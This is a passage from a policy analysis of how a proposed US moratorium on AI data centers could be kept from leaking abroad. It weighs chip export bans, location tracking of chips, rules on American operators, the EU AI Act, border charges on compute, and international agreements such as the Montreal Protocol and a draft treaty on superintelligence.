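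This is a serious gap, because more capacity moved to Canada and Norway than to Malaysia in Qu and colleagues' model. The Commerce Department could close it by extending the rule worldwide, and a law ordering the department to prohibit reexports would give it good reason to do so. But a chip company could challenge that extension in court. The bill's sponsors could avoid the dispute by stating in the bill that the ban covers foreign-made hardware produced with American technology, wherever it is going.

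### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried a less drastic form of worldwide control in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could import AI chips with few limits, while China and other countries under arms embargoes could import almost none. Most other countries could each import up to 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s.

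Large cloud companies could get approval to exceed the caps. An American company with the broadest approval had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% of it in any one capped country.

Those percentages would have slowed relocation if combined with a construction halt. A company with 10 GW at home and no way to add more could have built at most 10 GW abroad under that approval. No more than 1.4 GW of its 20 GW total could have been in Malaysia.

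The Trump administration never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded it and replaced the worldwide licence requirement with narrower ones, according to Holland & Knight.

| | AI Diffusion Rule | Commerce rule of November 2026 | Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Keep most advanced computing in the United States and allied countries | Keep Chinese firms from using American chips abroad | Slow AI until safeguards are in place |
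| American company building in Malaysia | Allowed within limits | Allowed without a licence if it reports monthly and does not serve restricted customers above the limit | Prohibited until Malaysia has comparable laws |
| American company building in Norway | Allowed | Allowed if it does not serve restricted customers above the limit | Prohibited if the ban reaches foreign-made chips |
| Status in early December 2026 | Rescinded | In force | Not passed |

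Export decisions under the diffusion rule depended on where a chip was going and who would own it. The bill would require officials to judge another country's labour, environmental and AI laws, which is much harder and could cause more disputes with allies.

### Why chips are easier to control than sites

A developer can choose among thousands of possible sites, but most AI chips outside China come from a few American designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Google. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones and earned about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all the high-speed memory that AI chips need.

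TSMC in turn depends on a few toolmakers. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. American companies supply other essential tools and some parts for ASML's machines. A competitor would need many years to replace any of these firms, so a government that can direct them can limit chip supplies without finding every data center.

The government can also count chips before they ship. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted shipments of its H200 chip to China. If each chip drew as much power as those in Nvidia's standard racks, the approvals covered more than 1.2 GW of computing, and the government could still have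 stopped the exports by revoking the licences.

A chip export ban could therefore reduce leakage far more than any rule about land. Under a halt alone, companies with chips intended for American sites would compete for space in the roughly 17 GW of capacity that SemiAnalysis expects outside the largest American markets in 2027. An effective export ban would keep most new American-designed chips out of those foreign sites, including sites unrelated to the halt.

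### Where the control weakens

The export ban would do little at first about chips already running abroad. American companies could rent them, as Chinese firms have done. The ban on in-country transfers might stop an owner from selling installed chips to a new user, but it would not make the current owner switch them off. The export ban would have more effect over time, because servers last about five years and the owners could not buy American replacements.

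Chinese chips are an alternative for some buyers. In May 2025 the export control agency BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could breach American rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to design or produce them. An American company in Johor would take that warning seriously, but a Malaysian company with no American business might not. But Chinese manufacturers can't yet meet even domestic demand, so they could not soon replace Nvidia elsewhere.

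Smuggling is the third weakness, and enforcement so far has been uneven. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At about $30,000 each, that is some 5,000 chips, compared with the 100,000 in Tencent's lease from Oracle. Taiwan and Singapore have also brought cases against people accused of diverting servers.

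The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major Nvidia customer, moved more slowly. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling. According to a New York Times report summarised by Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to them.

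These cases show that investigators can take a year or more to act against a large, well-known buyer, but not how many chips smugglers moved without being caught. The main illegal demand now comes from China. If the bill cut off almost every country, buyers in many more places would have a reason to pay smugglers, and BIS would have to monitor all of them.

Allies could also resist. The United States needs cooperation from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies would lose sales. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Match Act, a separate bill to restrict chipmaking tools, would have American officials negotiate with allies before imposing controls on foreign companies. The Sanders bill has no negotiating period and would cut off exports to the allies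 themselves.

Other governments can copy the foreign direct product rule. In October 2025 China announced controls on foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, which chip and tool manufacturers need. Later that month it agreed to suspend the controls for a year. An American ban that affected nearly every country would give more governments a reason to impose similar controls, or to fund chipmaking that doesn't use American technology.

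### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act would help combat smuggling by directing the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

A chip can help prove its location by answering a secure message from a server in a known place. The faster the answer arrives, the closer the chip must be. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than about 500 km away by fibre and cannot be in China. A slower answer proves much less, because network equipment can delay a signal from a nearby chip.

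Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. But on 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require foreign customers that specialise in renting AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for American government audits. Eastland reports that the announcement came three days before senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about its export compliance. The change suggests that a lack of political pressure was at least as much of an obstacle to tracking as the technology. A company's own software still needs independent testing.

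Tracking would suit the Sanders bill better than it suits rules about customers, because the bill bans hardware exports by country. Tracking could show that a chip licensed for one country had moved to another, but it could not recover the chip, identify everyone using it, or find chips that had gone abroad without the tracking software.

By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, along with the Match Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

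### "China First"

Critics in both parties object that a national halt would help China. Democratic Senator John Fetterman wrote that "A moratorium is China First", according to Fox News' *Sen Bernie Sanders and Rep Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez push proposal* (2026). NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production* reported that another Democratic senator, Mark Warner, called the idea "idiocy" and said China would move faster.

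Lacalle argues that China has plenty of power but lacks advanced chips, while the United States has the chips but struggles to supply power and win political approval. A moratorium, in his view, would worsen America's shortage while Chinese chipmakers caught up. He says China's data center capacity should grow from 32 GW at the end of 2025 to 40 GW a year later.

How quickly China would catch up depends on its chips. Lacalle puts 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 in the United States and 10% in China, without naming his source. He also cites a Chinese ministry's figure that the country's AI computing capacity rose by 146% in a year. If China kept up that pace while American capacity stood still, China would close a 7.2-to-1 gap in a little over two years. Catching up would probably take longer, because China's growth started from a small base and the ministry's figure may count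 weaker chips differently. But a halt with no end date could easily last two years.

The export ban does little to answer this objection. Existing rules keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, and the November rule restricts Chinese firms' access to them abroad. The bill would also block less advanced chips for AI data centers. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from such chips in China and nearby markets in the three months to October, so the loss would matter, but Huawei could keep expanding. The ban might even help Huawei, because Malaysian or Brazilian companies that could no longer buy American chips would have more reason to order Chinese ones.

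### Would investment go to allies?

Another objection is that an American halt would send data centers, jobs and tax revenue to friendly countries without slowing AI much. The siting studies make this plausible for a halt on construction alone. The export ban addresses this fairly well, at least if it covers chips made in Taiwan and shipped to Norway or Canada. Companies could still build data centers there, but they would lack new American-designed chips for them.

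The export ban would also hurt countries that never tried to attract American projects. A Norwegian hospital group that wanted to train its own AI model at scale, for example, could not import the hardware. An economist worried about lost American investment might find the ban reassuring on that point but still object to the harm to Nvidia and allied economies.

*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Bernie Sanders, 2026) argues that the export ban would stop a global race to replace workers or build dangerous AI, because other countries would have to adopt safeguards to get American hardware. Sanders also says a halt would give Congress time to understand the risks. The bill's findings quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in 2026 that they would support slowing AI if others did too.

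This reasoning is strongest for countries that depend on American chips and could easily pass the required laws. Canada might accept stricter AI rules in exchange for access to the chips. China already gets few of the best chips, so it would gain little by complying. Hassabis and Amodei made their support conditional on other countries slowing down, but the bill would stop American construction whether or not those countries did.

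### Prospects after the elections

The bill had little chance in March. Daly (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, reported that most lawmakers in both parties had rejected the idea. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Foreign Affairs Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9442*, 2026).

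The November elections improved the bill's position. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and will hold 56 in the Senate, including the independents who caucus with them. MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027* reports that 76% of voters in an NBC exit poll opposed new data centers in their own communities. That doesn't measure support for a national halt, because a voter can oppose a data center nearby and still want one built elsewhere in the country.

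Two weeks after the vote, a group of current and incoming House Democrats called on Congress to pass the bill, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The group included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which decides how most major bills reach the House floor. Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on Energy and Commerce, also supports a moratorium. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reported that Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has called for one too.

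The bill will lapse when the session ends in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects a similar proposal but thinks its support is unclear (Edwards, 2026, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*).

The bill does not appear to have enough votes to become law. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, four more than the Democrats have, and Fetterman opposes a halt. President Trump would probably veto the bill. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them.

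Narrower measures are more likely to pass. Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal have proposed the GRID Act, which would make large new data centers supply their own power instead of connecting to the grid. It could protect household bills, but a developer could comply by building a gas plant. The chip measures in the defence bill have support from both parties because they are aimed at China, but none of them would stop an American company from sending its chips to Norway.

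## Rules that follow the company or the customer: American operators abroad and the EU market

The United States could stop an American company from building in Norway even without controlling the company's chips, because a government can regulate its own companies wherever they do business. A government can also regulate what companies sell to its residents. The European Union (EU) does this with AI models, no matter where the companies trained them.

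### Who runs data centers outside the United States

An operator-based rule reaches only the capacity that a country's own companies run. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how much that is for the United States. In 2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. When it gave no clear answer, they searched news sites and industry databases. They reviewed every entry by hand and found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion.

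The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services from it. They used reported investment as a proxy for computing capacity because few projects have public chip counts.

| Operator | Projects | Investment | AI projects | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| From the host country (except China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
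| From another country | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

Richardson and colleagues combined the 48% with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is inside the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% brings the share over which the US government may have a legal claim to about 76%. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in the global cloud market at two thirds, including their business in the United States.

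The 48% could be too low or too high. If American companies run all the projects with no identified operator, their share is 84%. But little is public about data centers in China, so the dataset probably understates Chinese capacity and overstates the American share. A dollar also buys more computing in some countries than in others, and some of the planned projects may never open. The wording of the search may have favoured government-backed projects and deals with well-known companies.

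The definition of an operator is also broad enough to include Equinix, which mainly rents space and power to customers who install their own servers. The US government could order Equinix to stop expanding abroad, but Equinix could not report much about what its customers compute.

If the United States halted data-center construction, the nationality of whoever builds the replacement capacity would matter more than who runs today's data centers. If Amazon and Microsoft moved their construction abroad, they would operate the new sites themselves, so a rule that applies to American operators wherever they build could cover nearly all of the capacity that first moves overseas. The rule would cover less if American AI firms rented from foreign operators instead. Richardson and colleagues found large projects with no known American or Chinese operator in India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa.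 To reach such projects, the rule would have to cover the compute a company uses as well as the data centers it runs.

Few other governments could use this approach. Ireland, for example, has little to gain from regulating Irish operators abroad, because American companies run most of the large data centers in Ireland.

### Duties on the parent company

International law generally allows a state to regulate its nationals, including its companies, when they act abroad. A foreign subsidiary usually counts as a national of the country where it is registered, so the simplest approach is to put the duty on the American parent company.

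Congress could forbid American companies to build, buy or lease AI data centers above a certain size abroad, directly or through companies they control. The ban would need to cover leases, because otherwise a local developer could own the building and rent it to an American company.

A less severe law could limit the foreign share of a company's computing power, as the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule did for companies with its broadest approval. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* explains that eligibility depended on where a company or its ultimate parent was headquartered. American companies with this approval had to keep half their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 25% outside a list of allied countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden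 Exits*.

These ratios would have restrained leakage only after a company had used up its foreign allowance. To stop leakage immediately, a law would have to freeze each company's foreign capacity on the day the domestic halt began.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argues that keeping AI infrastructure on American soil is neither practical nor expedient because demand for compute is growing too fast. That is a good objection if the government wants plenty of computing at home and in allied countries. It has less force against a halt meant to slow AI by making compute scarce.

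### Limits on investment abroad

The US Treasury already restricts some American investment in foreign AI companies. Its current rules, in force since January 2025, apply to companies tied to China. Congress expanded the programme in December 2025 through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. The Treasury proposed new rules in October 2026 and asked for comments by 7 December.

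Under the current rules, an AI investment may be illegal, reportable or exempt, depending on the purpose of the company's AI system and how much compute the company used to train it. Treasury's proposal would ban covered investments in any company that is tied to a listed country and develops an AI system, however small, according to Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026). National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026) reports that the proposal covers new facilities and expansions as well as share purchases and joint ventures.

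An American parent would have to take "all reasonable steps" to prevent foreign companies it controls from making prohibited investments. Fines could reach twice the transaction's value, and the Treasury could force the investor to sell, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026) reports that the Treasury, in its first enforcement case, imposed a $200,000 penalty on an investor for failing to report an investment of about $92,000.

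The same formula would be a powerful deterrent for data centers. Epoch AI estimates that a 1 GW site costs $44 billion, so the maximum fine would be $88 billion. The Treasury has received only about 100 notifications since the programme began, and very large data center projects are also few enough for officials to review individually.

But the proposal applies only to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under its former president, Nicolás Maduro. It would not stop an American company from building in Canada, Norway or Malaysia. Congress would have to extend the programme to friendly countries, where most displaced capacity would probably go.

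Even then, a company could help pay for foreign construction without investing, by renting capacity and paying part of the price in advance, as Tencent agreed to do with Oracle. A limit on outbound investment would therefore have to cover large prepaid leases too.

### Security conditions on foreign sites

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East. The strikes cut power and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water did more damage. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) uses the attack to illustrate the risk a country takes when it puts important computing in an unstable region. It notes that defences against drones are expensive and may fail against a sustained attack.

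They also worry about spies or insiders stealing model weights, sabotaging equipment or gaining hidden access. A host government could use its own laws to demand data or change how a site operates. If American companies came to depend on foreign sites, the host could threaten their access during a dispute. The paper opens a nine-month research project and does not yet estimate how likely these risks are. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, funds the project, and Google has a commercial interest in where governments let it build.

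A government could respond by letting American companies serve users from foreign data centers but requiring them to train their most advanced models at home. Combined with a construction halt, this would do more to slow AI than a general security standard, because companies can move training more easily than work that has to be near users. The requirement would also need to cover inference for research, which Brookings counts as part of developing advanced models. Otherwise, a company could move much of its research abroad and keep only the training runs at home.

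Washington has often attached conditions to chip exports. In late 2024, Transformer, an AI news publication, reported that G42, an Abu Dhabi company building data centers as part of a deal with Microsoft, had promised to cut ties with Chinese suppliers. The Commerce Department was then starting a programme to give approved foreign data centers easier access to chips if they met security standards. The November 2026 rule ended that programme, according to Holland & Knight. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates, except in deals between preapproved companies, so officials can still set conditions case by case.

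Security conditions make foreign sites more expensive and rule out some host countries, but they don't limit how much a company builds. A company could build a 5 GW campus in Norway and still meet every condition.

### When the host country objects

A company operating abroad may be subject to conflicting laws from two governments. In 2013, American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeals court sided with the company. In 2018, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to produce data they control wherever they store it. EU privacy law generally does not recognise such foreign orders without an international agreement, so a provider may break one law by following the other. Britain and Australia have since made agreements with the United States to reduce these conflicts.

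In an earlier dispute, in June 1982, President Reagan banned foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, a Texas company, to deliver its compressors anyway. A Dutch court ordered another American-owned company to fulfil its contract, and Reagan lifted the ban in November.

A ban on new foreign data centers should cause less conflict, because governments rarely force a foreign company to start a project. The risk of conflict grows once the company has signed power contracts or hired builders. If Congress ordered Microsoft to abandon a half-built site in Norway, a Norwegian court could award damages, or another operator could take over the site. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate such claims with host countries.

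### Changing the company's nationality

Some companies might try to escape an operator-based rule by becoming foreign. To reduce their taxes, American companies used to merge with a smaller foreign company and put the new parent in a country such as Ireland. Since 2004, US tax law has treated the new parent as American if the old company's shareholders own at least 80% of it. Pfizer abandoned a $160 billion merger with the Irish company Allergan in 2016, after the Treasury tightened related rules.

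A law on data centers could use a similar ownership test. It could also consider where managers make decisions and where the company does most of its business, as the Treasury's investment proposal does. That proposal also covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, so an American founder who moved to Dubai would still have duties under it.

A company could instead sell its foreign data centers and rent back the computing power, without changing the buildings or who uses them. The Chinese operator GDS now holds only a minority stake in DayOne, its former international business, so DayOne's sites in Johor would no longer count as Chinese under a 50% ownership test. A rule on American companies would therefore need to count the compute they rent from businesses they used to own.

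New companies are harder to cover. A start-up that registers in Abu Dhabi, raises its money there and hires few Americans was never an American company, so an operator-based rule could not reach it. An export ban still could, because the start-up would need chips.

### The EU AI Act

A company can reincorporate in another country more easily than it can give up a large market. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers AI systems run outside the EU if people use their output in the EU. Training a model abroad does not remove these duties. The Act's preamble makes this explicit for copyright: a provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law wherever it trained the model.

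Most providers of general-purpose models must document the models' training and testing and publish a summary of the training data. The strictest duties apply to models that pose a systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would pass that threshold in about three days. The provider of a systemic-risk model must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The European Commission can fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order them to withdraw a model.

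If an American halt pushed a training run from Ohio to Canada, or to a country with weak AI laws, the developer would still have the same duties under the Act when it offered the model in the EU. But the Act does not limit how many data centers a company builds or how much compute it uses. A developer that crosses the threshold has to do more testing and paperwork, but can then train an even larger model.

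Models that a company never offers in the EU are mostly outside the Act. Many models that it uses only internally are also outside the Act, and these could include one it uses to develop more advanced AI. A company may also decide that a particular product is not worth offering in the EU. In 2024, Meta said it would withhold from the EU a model that could process images because of regulatory uncertainty.

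The EU could try to use market access to limit building, for example by refusing models trained in data centers that opened after an agreed date. California's pork law works in a similar way. But officials can inspect a farm more easily than they can establish which foreign chips trained a model, and other governments might challenge the rule as a trade barrier. The rule's effect would also depend on how much a company sells in the EU. A company that earned 20% of its revenue there might give that up if it expected a much larger data center to increase its revenue elsewhere by more.

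### Charging for compute at the border

A tax could discourage the use of foreign compute without banning it. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a tax on data centers encourages companies to compute where taxes are lower. They expect a tax on consumption to cause less leakage, because customers move less easily than computing does. But a tax on each token that users buy would miss much of the computing used for training. A tax on rented computing time would favour companies that own their data centers, unless it also covered their internal use.

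The EU faced a similar problem with carbon. Its factories pay for their emissions, so production could move to countries where pollution is cheaper. Under the EU's carbon border levy, importers of goods such as steel and cement must pay for the emissions from making them, less any carbon price already paid abroad. A levy on AI services could use the same calculation:

**border charge = compute used for domestic customers × (domestic charge − charge already paid abroad)**

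Suppose a country taxes AI chip use at $0.50 per chip-hour. A foreign company uses 10 million chip-hours to serve customers there and has already paid $0.10 an hour in tax abroad. It owes the remaining $0.40 an hour, or $4 million. Training is harder to assign to one country. If the model took 50 million chip-hours to train and the country provides 10% of its revenue, tax officials might add 5 million chip-hours, or another $2 million at the same rate.

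Customs officers can't measure the compute behind an AI model's answer the way they can weigh a shipment of steel. The tax authority would need the company's records and would have to assume a high figure for companies that refused to provide them. Collecting the tax would be more familiar, because governments outside the United States already tax foreign digital services through the seller, as Faivre and Cen note.

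A construction halt doesn't set a tax rate that a border charge could match, so officials would have to base the charge on the difference between compute prices at home and abroad. If the halt raised the price at home to $3 per chip-hour while the price abroad stayed at $2, a $1 charge would remove the savings from using foreign data centers. The charge would also leave residents paying more for all AI services.

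A border charge would not affect a company that moved to Norway to serve customers in Japan. A halt could also make computing cheaper for the rest of the world, because the blocked projects would no longer compete for chips. Carbon policy has a similar problem. When some countries burn less fuel, its price falls and others burn more. In 2012, Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford compared economic models and found an average leakage rate of 12% without border charges and 8% with them. These figures are not a forecast of leakage from a data center halt, but they suggest that a border charge would remove only part of it.

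A tax may be easier to enact than a ban. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass major tax laws with a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. The Democrats' 56 Senate seats would be enough for that, though President Trump could still veto the tax.

### Threats to leave

Companies often warn that regulation will drive them away, but they do not always follow through. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and later that year OpenAI announced an office in Dublin. In 2025 the company warned the US government that "regulatory arbitrage" would move AI development to places with little oversight. In a survey by the British industry group Tech Nation, 43% of founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad,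 though this does not show how many would actually move.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) replies that well-designed safety rules need not slow companies down or drive away investment. He cites Anu Bradford's argument that Europe trails the United States in technology mainly because of its fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive labour and immigration laws. China also has rules, and Abiri reports that its regulators delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by about six months for a security assessment.

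Some of Abiri's evidence is weaker. British financial firms that completed a supervised testing programme attracted 6.6 times as much investment as others, but the regulator chose which firms could enter and may have picked better businesses. He also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main source of growth, but the question was about digital assets, not AI. He concedes that badly designed rules can be costly, especially for small firms.

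His argument works better for the EU AI Act than for a construction halt. A company can comply with a testing rule and keep operating, but no amount of testing or paperwork would let it build during a halt. A halt therefore gives the company a stronger reason to move, which makes its threat to do so more believable.

Abiri also notes that, on a popular ranking, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. He concludes that a country gains little lasting advantage by dropping its safety rules. But if competitors can catch up that quickly, a country that stops building could soon lose its lead, which supports part of the case against acting alone.

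A company that moves only its training escapes a construction halt but not an operator-based rule or the EU AI Act. It would also have to change its ownership or management to escape the operator-based rule. Escaping the Act would require it to stop serving European customers, which Altman quickly decided against.

### Orbit and the sea

Data centers in orbit would still be subject to national law. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it, and governments must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. The United States also licenses launches by American companies, so it could refuse to let SpaceX launch AI chips during a halt.

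At sea, a country has full authority up to 12 nautical miles from its coast. It can also regulate fixed structures used for business up to 200 nautical miles out. Beyond that, a ship is mainly subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies. If an American company registered a floating data center in Panama, a rule on American operators could still apply.

The known examples of data centers in orbit and under the sea are tiny compared with the sites that halts block on land. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite with a single H100 in November 2025. Microsoft ran 864 servers on the seabed off Scotland from 2018 to 2020 and later ended the project. A Chinese company has built the first part of a planned 24 MW underwater data center near Shanghai. Supplying 100 MW in orbit would take about a quarter of a square kilometre of solar panels, plus large radiators to shed the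 heat.

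## International agreements: closing the gap by widening the covered territory

Companies can avoid a halt by building in countries that stay outside it, so governments could try to agree on one limit for all countries. Such an agreement is hard to reach because a country can gain by staying out, even if it would prefer a general limit to none.

### Why countries stay out

An invented example with ten identical countries shows the problem. A country that hosts large data centers gains 4 points from taxes, jobs and investment. Because the risks of AI cross borders, every country, including the host, loses 1 point for each country that hosts. Each country ends up with 4 − 10 = −6 if all ten host and 0 if all ten refuse, so they would all prefer a general limit.

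But a country that decides alone gains 4 points from hosting and suffers only 1 point of the harm it causes. Hosting leaves it 3 points better off whatever the other nine do, so without an agreement all ten host.

Now suppose that the countries that refuse data centers form a club, and each member restricts its trade with outsiders, so an outsider loses 0.5 points for each member.

| Other countries already in the club | Gain from hosting | Trade penalty | Net gain from staying out |
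|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 |

A club of four countries does not last, because a member that leaves is penalized by only the three others and is better off outside. Once seven of the ten countries have joined, the other three gain by joining too, and then no country wants to leave.

Trade penalties also hurt the countries that impose them. If each member loses 0.3 points for every country it shuts out, the remaining countries join only after eight others have. Leakage weakens the club even more. If each member's halt instead sends 0.3 points of extra business to the one country outside the club, that country gains 5.7 points from hosting and loses 4.5 to trade penalties, so it stays out even when the other nine have joined.

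Real countries differ in what they can withhold. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would be a small club, but they could deny outsiders nearly all of the best AI chips. The example also assumes that every government sees the same harm, but a government that expects AI to do mostly good would not want the limit at all.

Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, thinks countries with similar interests may form clubs to harmonise their AI rules, but expects the high stakes and differing interests to make this difficult. Harmonisation would limit regulatory arbitrage, in which companies choose the most lenient country, without subjecting companies to many incompatible laws.

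### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a working example of a club with a trade penalty. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It could take effect only after at least 11 countries, with two thirds of the world's consumption of these chemicals, had ratified it. This kept the first countries to ratify from being bound by a club too small to work.

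From 1990, members could not import the chemicals from non-members. A later amendment banned exports to non-members from 1993, and members also stopped importing refrigerators, car air conditioners and other listed products that contained the chemicals. Members could exempt non-members that met the same limits.

Two dozen countries signed the protocol in 1987, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), argued that the trade rules were essential to this success. South Korea, the usual example, exported many goods that contained CFCs or needed them in manufacturing, and it joined in 1992, before the export ban took effect.

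Members also offered incentives to join. China and India held out until richer countries agreed in 1990 to help pay for the change, and developing countries got ten extra years to comply. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, which made joining cheaper. These incentives came within a few years of each other, so it is hard to tell how many countries joined because of the trade ban alone.

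A ban on AI chips could be a stronger penalty than one on CFCs, because many countries could build a CFC plant, while very few could make an advanced chip. But countries would also give up more by joining. A country that gave up CFCs could still have refrigerators, but one that accepted a tight limit on compute would have no other way to train large models.

Computing services are also harder to stop at a border than goods. The protocol's members considered banning imports made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. They dropped the idea in 1993 as impractical. Trade restrictions on AI services face the same difficulty, as would a border charge on compute.

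Atmospheric measurements can reveal violations of the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Bitcoin's hashrate similarly shows how much mining is happening worldwide, but no public measurement shows the world's total AI computing.

### A draft treaty on superintelligence

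In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that also uses trade to persuade countries to join. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that considers superintelligence an extinction risk. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They want to postpone it until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades.

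By one estimate, an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If only the United States and China paused, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The draft agreement therefore puts the United States and China in charge at first, each with a veto, and is meant to include every other country.

The main limits apply to the number of operations used to train a model:

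| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| More than 10²² operations, but below those limits | Needs approval and monitoring |
| 10²² operations or fewer | No approval needed |

The top limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, and people could keep using existing models.

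The draft also requires members to register their chips. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. This threshold is about one forty-seventh of the limit in the Commerce Department's November rule on remote access. Members would have 120 days to find these chips, move them to declared facilities where necessary, and submit a register of them. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

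Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because training on so few chips is slow. At half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the chips would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

Owners could keep their chips, and large data centers could stay where they are. Inspectors would check how the chips were used, with help from cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. If inspectors could not rule out a banned training run, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Members would also track new chips from the factory onward and halt production anywhere this tracking was not possible.

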